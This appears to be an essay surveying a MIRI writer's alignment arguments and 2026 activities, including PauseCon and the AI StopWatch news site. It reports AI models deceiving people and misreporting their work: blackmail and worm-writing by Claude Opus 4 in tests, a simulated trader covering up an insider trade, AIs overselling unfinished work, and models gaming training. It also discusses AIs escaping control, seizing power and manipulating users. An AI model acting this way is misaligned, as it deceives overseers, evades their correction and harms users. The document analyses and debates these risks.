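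Rogero sees only two ways to align an AI with human values. One is to write the values down formally, which philosophers have tried to do for millennia with modest success. The other is to make the AI want to work them out for itself. He describes this as implementing people's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The second approach needs a training target that reliably produces this motive, and Rogero says labs don't have one. He doesn't think human ratings, a written constitution, debates between AIs in front of a human judge, or weak AIs auditing strong ones would produce it. He doesn't think copying human behaviour would either, because behaviour is only the surface of people's drives.

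Competence also tends to grow under almost any training that rewards solving problems, and he sees no similar pull toward kindness or humour. He therefore expects a developer who split their effort evenly between competence and such traits to progress much faster on competence.

The musket reply is funny, but it assumes the target is very far away, which is the point in dispute. Rogero's real argument is his list of methods he doesn't think would work, and he gives little reason for rejecting each one. He does invite readers to suggest a third way.

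### What "badly misaligned" means

Much of the argument over *LLMs are badly misaligned* is about the word "misaligned". Rogero uses "alignment" to mean that a superintelligence would steer the world in much the same direction whether it implemented the human's CEV or the AI's own. This standard is far stricter than good behavior, since an AI could be polite and useful in every conversation and still fail to meet it. He thinks current models have misaligned goals to the extent that they have goals at all, and that current training methods do almost nothing to change this.

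In an earlier comment he proposed a test of what AIs learn from written rules. He asked readers to pick a few of the roughly 60 principles in the constitution Anthropic then used to train Claude, and consider whether they would want to be ruled by a mind that pushed those words as far as physically possible. This is a good way to show that the list leaves things out, but it assumes the AI would push the words that far.

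*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AIs are helpful to most people most of the time. But it argues that an AI with strange drives would also behave helpfully in ordinary cases, so only unusual cases can distinguish it from a nice one, and some of those look bad. In tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and wrote computer worms. ChatGPT eggs on people with psychosis even though it says nobody should.

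Critics answer that some of these tests show a model trying to please. In one, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal insider trade and covered it up. A critic argued that it had guessed its manager wanted the profit and preferred not to know how the model made it. The model nearly always made such trades when the experimenters strongly encouraged them, and almost never when they strongly forbade them. This does look more like obedience than a hidden agenda, but a model that breaks the law unless told not to still isn't very reassuring.

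Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disagrees with Rogero even by Rogero's own standard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and says that choosing between the CEV of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be close, but he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about later models, partly because the bad personalities that labs have encountered so far were easy to recognise. One reply disputed this worry, arguing that such personalities come from human writing and so won't become superhuman.

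Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had taken a middle position in June 2025. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he finds it implausible that today's language models are only acting nice to hide their scheming, but he expects scheming by default from a different kind of AI that he thinks will come later.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AIs safely even if they are misaligned, has since partly agreed with Rogero. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he wrote that AIs oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. He called this misalignment in "a mundane behavioral sense". A commenter replied that current AIs generally admit to mistakes when asked, for example, and don't secretly steer money toward causes they like. Another reader brought up experiments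 in which models had gamed their training, and was told that the researchers had made this abnormally easy.

None of this settles Rogero's claim. Sloppy work is a reason to doubt that models are trying to do what people want, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with unlimited power. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of this if he is right that an AI with alien goals would usually behave well. Hubinger and Rogero are both guessing what a model would want after long reflection, which nobody can yet check.

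### Can an AI be smart enough to help and too weak to rebel?

Many people who accept that alignment is hard hope to hand the problem to AI. In the fourth post, Rogero discusses Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs better than top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other work people do on computers. Greenblatt supposes these AIs are aligned closely enough with what the company wanted.

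Rogero puts the chance that such abilities would be enough to take over the world at about 60%. He is over 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment would wonder why it should do so. He argues that any set of instructions contains trade-offs, and an AI that checked every trade-off with a human would never get anything done. An AI that resolves them well must be good at making sense of competing values, so it would probably be good at making sense of its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AIs really want. He finds it hard to believe that such an AI would never notice that its goals differ from its makers' goals.

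There might be a level of ability at which an AI could solve alignment but couldn't defeat humanity or build a successor that could. Rogero thinks labs couldn't build an AI within such a narrow range using current tools, and would rush past it anyway.

One commenter pointed out that the plan doesn't rely on the AI's ignorance. People who work on AI control, which means getting useful work out of AIs that may be hostile, assume that the AI may know it is misaligned. Rogero replied that an AI smart enough to solve alignment could probably escape control too, but that he wanted to study the subject before saying more. This leaves a large gap in the post, since control is the main proposal for using untrusted AIs.

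Greenblatt asked why Rogero assumed that the AI had bad goals. Rogero answered that it was part of the premise, because anyone who could build a powerful AI with good goals wouldn't need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt replied that aligning an AI just capable enough to take over the research might be much easier than aligning one that is wildly superhuman. Rogero thought that nobody can engineer specific goals into weak AIs either, and asked whether Greenblatt meant full alignment with human values. Greenblatt instead meant an AI that robustly pursues what people intended while it does safety research and manages the situation for them.

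Greenblatt has the stronger argument here. Rogero's answer works only if aligning a human-level researcher is about as hard as aligning a superintelligence, and he doesn't show that it is. But Greenblatt concedes a lot. He doesn't think the default path is safe, or that even a big effort by the leading company would make it safe. He claims only that more work could substantially lower the risk. He also accepts that an AI able to take over all safety work could take over the world if it were misaligned, but he thinks weaker AIs could still do plenty of useful work under control.

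How useful that work is depends on what the problem is like. One commenter compared alignment to an excavation that a huge number of ordinary diggers could finish if the ground is all sand, but that no amount of human-level labour could finish if there is bedrock underneath. The book takes the second view, arguing that solving alignment would require an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses. One reviewer disagreed and thought AI agents that people could trust with year-long tasks would be enough. Outside MIRI's circle, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also argues against a plan to build an expert AI researcher first and have it solve alignment afterwards, though it is much more optimistic than Rogero about ordinary deep learning.

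### "Optimize this processor"

Greenblatt's weaker standard is close to what many people call intent alignment. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, says the broadest definition of that term is Hubinger's, which covers any AI that does more or less what people want, for any reason. Herd usually uses the term more narrowly, for an AI that follows a person's instructions as that person meant them at the time. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, he complains that people still plan to give AIs human values, which he thinks is nearly impossible in the near term.

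In *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Rogero argues that people and companies don't have a single coherent intent for an AI to follow. He concludes that an AI must either work out what its developers would want on reflection, which comes close to implementing their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), or at some point badly misjudge what they want. He says at the start that he is confused about the idea and would like someone to correct him.

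One of his examples is the request "Optimize this processor". An engineer who gives an AI this request hasn't specified whether speed, power use or cost matters most, how much the AI may spend, or when to stop. A competent human colleague would ask one or two questions, stay within the project's budget and hand over a better chip. The colleague wouldn't need a theory of the engineer's deepest values to do this, and the engineer could easily tell whether the work was what they meant. So Herd's narrow version of intent alignment makes sense in the ordinary case.

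Specifying what it means to "optimize" a chip gets harder as the AI gets more powerful. A human colleague can't cover the Earth in processors, so the engineer has never had to decide how much of the planet to use for the chip. An AI that could do this needs to know that "optimize" excludes it and countless other things nobody thought to rule out. That makes the request badly incomplete but not incoherent. An AI could handle many of the gaps by refusing to do anything drastic without permission, which requires much less than a full account of what the engineer values.

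Herd agreed that the long-term version makes little sense, since people rarely have settled intentions that far ahead, but defended the short-term version. Rogero then asked what the AI would do if a disgruntled programmer hijacked the channel that carried its instructions. If it obeyed, it would care about the channel rather than its developers. If it refused, it must have some other way of knowing what they want, which would be harder for them to inspect. In 2024 he had similarly warned that even obedient superintelligences would be ruinous if someone stole one and removed its safeguards. These are serious security problems, but companies face milder versions of them with human employees and forged emails, and people don't conclude from those that following instructions is incoherent.

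In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) makes a broader objection to the book that also applies here. He argues that an AI with alien motives can still be safe, as long as it follows instructions safely in the situations that matter. On this view, the AI doesn't need to want what people want in every situation, so it doesn't need their CEV.

Rogero argues that nobody can make an AI follow a particular group's intent without nearly solving alignment. If he is right, a dictator can't use superintelligence to stay in power forever without doing the same. Rogero expects that anyone who tried would die along with everyone else.

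### Does partial alignment help?

*Alignment progress doesn't compensate for higher capabilities* considers a compromise in which labs make AIs a bit smarter and a bit better aligned at each step. Rogero thinks this fails because an AI with different goals from its makers could always get more of what it wants by seizing power, so the outcome depends only on whether it is smart enough to notice this and succeed. He compares training away bad behaviour to putting ever stronger lids on a drum while the pressure inside builds. In the previous post, he says that even a somewhat superhuman AI that was 98% aligned would kill everyone.

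A simple calculation shows when this is right. Suppose an AI gets a share *c* of what it wants by cooperating, everything if it rebels and wins, and nothing if it rebels and loses. Rebelling is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above *c*. An AI that gets 20% of what it wants by cooperating should rebel once its chance of winning is above 20%, while one that gets 98% should wait until its chance is above 98%. Partial alignment therefore helps a great deal while the AI might lose, and stops helping once it is almost certain to win. Rogero is describing an AI that is almost certain to win, but Greenblatt's plan is mostly about AIs that might lose. Rogero allows exceptions for AIs that are extremely close to aligned, or that combine narrow abilities with a willingness to accept correction, but he thinks both are well out of reach.

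Rogero's second argument concerns a company Greenblatt imagined, which spends 5% of its resources on preventing takeover, beyond the safety work that helps its products anyway. Greenblatt's guess, which he called "really stupid", was that humanity would be fine if more than 100,000 AI researchers could do the equivalent of 20 years' work before AI became much more capable than they were. Rogero thinks there is about a 70% chance that any workforce able to solve alignment could also defeat humanity. Even if it couldn't, he doesn't see why a company that spends 95% of its effort on capabilities should expect to solve the harder problem first.

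Greenblatt answers that capabilities research may depend more heavily on scarce computing power, so extra researchers would speed up alignment more. Rogero says the difference would have to be at least several orders of magnitude to make up for both the spending and the difficulty. The spending accounts for only a factor of 19 (95 divided by 5). If "several orders of magnitude" means a factor of a thousand, and progress is proportional to effort, alignment would have to be about 53 times as hard as capabilities. Rogero may well believe this, since he guesses that only about 0.1% of the work needed to align superintelligence will be done by the time AIs can take over safety research. But most of the argument depends on that guess.

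### Learning as they go

The seventh post, *Labs lack the tools to course-correct*, argues that labs couldn't fix their mistakes once AIs are building better AIs, because a misaligned system with that much power would already have won. Greenblatt largely agrees about that stage. He thinks humanity would be doomed if people handed the research over to seriously misaligned AIs, but that people can still recover from mistakes before then. Rogero expects little progress on alignment in that earlier period, so he predicts in the eighth post that brilliant AIs won't be docile.

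An Anthropic essay proposes building many largely independent safeguards so that developers can catch a misaligned model and change course. But the safeguards have to keep working on models smarter than the ones people tested them on. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this problem because nobody can safely rehearse with an AI that is able to kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares some of this worry. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as writing that problems seem particularly likely when AIs become more powerful than humans, because they then have many more ways to deceive people.

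Labs have since made AI part of their research. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the field, cites OpenAI's account of how its research team uses coding agents and says they took off there in 2026. This is some evidence for Greenblatt's view that AIs can do useful work without taking over. But writing code for researchers falls far short of solving alignment, and the quick uptake fits Rogero's prediction that labs wouldn't linger at a safe level of ability.

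Greenblatt's own complaint from April 2026 also counts against handing alignment research over to AIs soon. If AIs oversell sloppy work mostly on large, difficult tasks, people should trust them least with alignment research, because mistakes there are hard to spot.

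## 2026: essays, activism and a daily news site

In 2026 Rogero turned from the alignment debate to shorter, more personal essays. Between March and May he published eight posts of his own on the EA Forum, seven of which had first appeared on his blog, Subatomic Articles. They include a mock retirement notice on 1 April, *Civilization as a tower of holes* on 13 May and *On getting unstuck* on 17 May. The two about what people worried about AI can do scored highest with forum readers, *We do not live by course alone* with 52 points and *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* with 45. None of the other six got more than 11.

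MIRI still lists him as a writer and editor. His signed work there in 2026 is mostly memos and plain-language summaries of MIRI's papers. In *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*, published by MIRI in May, he described how an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and quoted mathematicians who had checked the proof and thought it a real breakthrough. His last listed EA Forum post, from 21 July, is a colleague's article with a short note from him. MIRI updated one of his memos later, on 13 October.

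### "None; go do stuff instead"

Newcomers to AI safety who book an advice call with Rogero often ask which course to take next, and he often tells them not to take one. He has taught such courses and thinks some are good, but he keeps meeting people who have finished a couple and are wondering which programme to try next.

He tells them to apply to MATS, a popular research training programme, if it suits them, and then start on something they can do right now. They can contact their representative, which he had also suggested in his February 2025 guide. They can also pick a narrow topic, set a deadline a few weeks away and finish something, even if it isn't very good. Later they can show it to the programmes they apply to as proof of initiative.

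His example is a short memo on how outsiders could use publicly available information (open-source intelligence) to help enforce the European Union's AI Act. The memo took about a month of part-time work, but it was the final project for an AI safety course, so it is a better argument for courses that make students produce something than for skipping courses.

A commenter with 22 years in the technology industry objected that making things takes time many people don't have. The commenter also thought that a few organisations control the field's money and opportunities and dismiss work by anyone without their approval. Rogero agreed about time and said that people who are barely coping shouldn't force themselves, but he disagreed about the organisations. He wrote that the world would look very different if any organisation he had worked for controlled the narrative, and that he had himself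 taken direction from a high school dropout. The commenter then asked him to name one outsider, with no ties to these groups and no large following, who had changed how the field thinks or spends its money, but Rogero didn't name anyone.

Rogero's own career gives each of them some support, since he got in by volunteering but still needed BlueDot and then MIRI to hire him.

### Could someone rule the world with a superintelligence?

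On 2 April Rogero published a dialogue about the fear that whoever builds superintelligence will rule forever. He based it on a conversation he had had at least twice and called the other speaker Norm. He agrees with Norm that today's AI already makes surveillance and censorship easier. But he thinks permanent rule by a few technocrats is unlikely because he expects them to die along with everyone else, as he did in his October 2025 posts.

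Norm picks Elon Musk as the ruler and has him tell a superintelligence to terraform Mars. An AI that took this literally might use up the Earth for materials. Musk could forbid that, but no set of instructions covers everything, so at some point the AI has to use its own judgement.

Norm then suggests an AI that does what Musk *means*. Such an AI has to know whether Musk would give up the California redwoods to reach Mars a few months sooner. His answer may depend on how the AI asks, and the AI can change what he wants by talking to him. If it will obey any order he gives, it has an incentive to make him want things that are easy to provide. Rogero thinks this ends with "AI piloting an Elon-shaped flesh puppet". To avoid that, the AI would have to care about the person Musk would want to become, which amounts to implementing one man's coherent extrapolated volition. Rogero doubts that anyone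 could aim for less than that, succeed, and still get a good result, even for Musk.

He agrees the fear would be justified if somebody did solve alignment. He suspects it might be harder to aim an AI at one person's values than at everyone's, but he isn't confident. A cruel person's values would not produce a bearable world, but an average person's might, since most people care about their friends and family, who care about others in turn. He thinks governance and transparency could probably deal with this, and he would be much less worried if choosing whose values to use were the only problem left.

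The argument is strongest for an AI with practically unlimited power, but a would-be dictator can do a lot with a weaker one. It only has to obey him long enough to win a coup or run a secret police force, not protect his deepest interests for centuries. The only commenter similarly argued that mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated internal security are all possible with weaker AI than it would take to cause human extinction. Rogero accepts at the start that current AI can concentrate power but then sets the subject aside, so he gives no reason to think this kind of dictatorship is unlikely.

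### PauseCon

PauseAI US, a nonprofit largely separate from the global organisation PauseAI, campaigns for a global treaty to halt frontier AI development. In mid-April it held PauseCon, a conference in Washington where volunteers learned to lobby, met congressional staff and protested at the Capitol. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had ruled out organising protests, and Rogero attended in a personal capacity.

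He wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that he agreed with PauseAI's platform more than arguments online had led him to expect. Its leaders told volunteers to obey the law, stay nonviolent and say frankly what worried them. One talk recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", which seemed to him to conflict with the rest, but the lobbying workshop taught people to have polite, professional conversations.

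Volunteers were to ask each office to back a treaty and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. More moderately, they could ask it to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced in September 2025. Rogero had mixed feelings about the bill. Some people told him it was mainly meant to send a message, while others called it solid transparency regulation. He thought it was probably worth promoting and brought it up in a meeting he held alone.

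PauseAI's case for a treaty was that China doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that enemies cooperated during the Cold War, that a ban already has wide support, and that governments could verify a deal because the supply chain for AI chips has many bottlenecks. Rogero had just written about two of these points for MIRI. In March he wrote a plain-language *Summary* (2026) of a paper by his colleagues Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart on how governments could check that others were keeping an agreement. Governments would need to know where the chips are, how people are using them, and what the resulting AIs can do.

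His April 2026 memo for MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. Later additions include a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and a September warning from China's main AI standards body that AI may come to improve itself faster than people can anticipate or control.

These statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI, or at least want to be seen to worry. They are weaker evidence that China would agree to a halt, because none of the quoted officials proposes one. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, came closest in 2023 when he said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A government could want that ability and still race to build the most capable AI. Yi Zeng, a scientist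 who helps lead China's AI safety institute, signed an open letter calling for a pause, but that doesn't commit his government to anything.

Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI company Conjecture, told the volunteers about a staffer who had asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy had replied that of course it would be dumb for the United States to pause alone, and that it should negotiate as it had in the Cold War. He also advised people to say "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty", because the Senate has to ratify treaties. Rogero pointed out that "treaty" fits on a sign, and thought the advice was good for a think tank expert but unnecessary for a worried voter.

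PauseAI arranged meetings for at least sixty people. Rogero's favourite was at the office of Veronica Escobar, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, where he explained the danger and PauseAI's organising director, Felix De Simone, covered the policy. Staffers asked him good questions, including how soon he expected dangerous AI. But he found it hard to judge how the meetings had gone, because staffers are paid to be friendly. All the offices he visited belonged to Democrats, who had little influence over Republican-controlled committees.

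The protest was his first. Passers-by didn't pay it much attention, and he valued it more for making the volunteers feel part of a movement. He came away hopeful and more willing to do something similar again. His account is much better evidence that PauseAI US is well organised than that it is changing minds in Congress, since he reports no commitment from any office he visited. The group hoped to grow from about 30 local chapters to about 75 by the end of the year.

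### Which safety research to support

Commenters argued about one of PauseAI's talking points, "We cautiously support some technical safety work." One reader thought it was insane to treat this as a moderate position. The reader expected someone to build human-level AI unless governments agreed to stop, because plenty of researchers see no danger and computing keeps getting cheaper. In the reader's view, worried researchers who avoid useful work can delay this a little but can't prevent it, so anyone who can imagine a project advancing alignment should pursue it, even if it might also advance capabilities.

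Rogero guessed at PauseAI's reasons without fully endorsing them. He wrote that some work called safety research is really capabilities research, and that some depends so heavily on the labs for computing power and model access that the labs can influence it. Rogero himself supports many forms of alignment research, including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), even though he expects most of them to fail, and he thinks many would advance capabilities very little.

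He rejects two other kinds of work. Some projects pursue the wrong goal or are mislabeled, such as Musk's plan for an AI that "seeks truth", or training a model to avoid a politically sensitive topic. Others, such as automating AI research, mostly make AI more powerful. "The faster you build it, the sooner you die," he wrote. He accepted that alignment matters more than capabilities, as medicine matters more than poison, but said it is still a bad idea to drink a cup that is mostly poison.

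The reader conceded that the complaint had been about PauseAI, not Rogero, and the two held similar views on interpretability. Rogero has the better case on automation. Automated AI research could plausibly advance alignment, and the labs hope it will, so the reader's rule would allow one of the fastest ways to make AI more powerful. A small delay is also worth more if it gives governments time to reach the agreement that the reader thought necessary.

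But Rogero doesn't explain how to tell when safety research is mostly harmful. He deliberately chose obvious examples to show that bad safety research exists, and they don't help much in judging a project that might greatly advance both alignment and capabilities. Another commenter defended PauseAI's caution differently, saying that capabilities are so far ahead that even much more money probably wouldn't solve alignment in time.

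### AI StopWatch

MIRI spent most of 2025 launching *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an advertisement for communications staff, it promised that 2026 would be "a year of ambitious experimentation" in reaching new audiences. It said the team had plenty to say and mainly lacked ways to deliver it. MIRI also sought writers who could turn technical reports into short explainers, which is much of what Rogero did for MIRI that year.

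One of the experiments was AI StopWatch, a news site on the newsletter platform Substack. Parts of the communications team launched it in May after a month of private testing. Mitchell Howe wrote an introductory article, which Rogero reposted on the EA Forum because Howe had no account there.

Howe wanted a site he could recommend to his mother, his representative in Congress, and journalists who don't follow AI insiders. He thinks people who keep up with the news are more likely to speak up about AI, but that the news is hard to follow because reporters start from incompatible assumptions. On the same day, one reporter may assume that AI is about to take every job and another that it is a useless scam. StopWatch publishes two to five posts every day and collects them each evening into an email digest and a podcast of 10 to 20 minutes.

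The site's tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", makes its position clear, which fits MIRI's 2024 rule against hidden intentions. The site also covers jobs, robots and privacy. In MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, Alana Horowitz Friedman and Rob Bensinger say they hope this wider coverage will make people who don't worry about extinction more willing to hear MIRI's case. However, the tagline may put off some of those readers.

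Howe counted the assumptions behind news coverage to back up his complaint about it. Over six months, he and his colleagues added about 3,400 articles, videos and other items to a database. Anthropic's Claude Opus identified up to four unstated assumptions in each. Once a week, Claude grouped the latest assumptions and Howe charted how the groups ranked. The idea that AI might cause extinction became a little more common after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April, but claims that such fears are dangerous scaremongering, or a way to hype AI companies, soon became far more common.

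Howe calls the method crude and tells readers not to rely on it much. The staff chose the items, so the chart partly reflects what they happened to read. Howe also suggests that surges of stories about AI in war "somewhat suppress" the idea that human qualities are irreplaceable. A ranking can create this effect by itself, because when one group moves up, another has to move down even if it is as common as before. The absolute totals, which are also on his dashboard, are a better way to check.

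It is unclear whether Rogero writes for StopWatch. MIRI credits its "writers and analysts" as a group, and Howe doesn't name his colleagues on the project. In his note on the repost, Rogero says only that he will forward messages from would-be guest writers to Howe.

StopWatch also addresses the team's weakness on current events, which Gretta Duleba had admitted in 2024. Running the site takes staff time, and one EA Forum reader guessed that it must take a lot and asked how much. MIRI had less money for experiments than it wanted. It set out to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025), and reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all the available matching funds.

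It had also advertised for an analyst to measure which outreach was working. The June announcement mentions a survey of people's views before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, but gives no audience figures for StopWatch.
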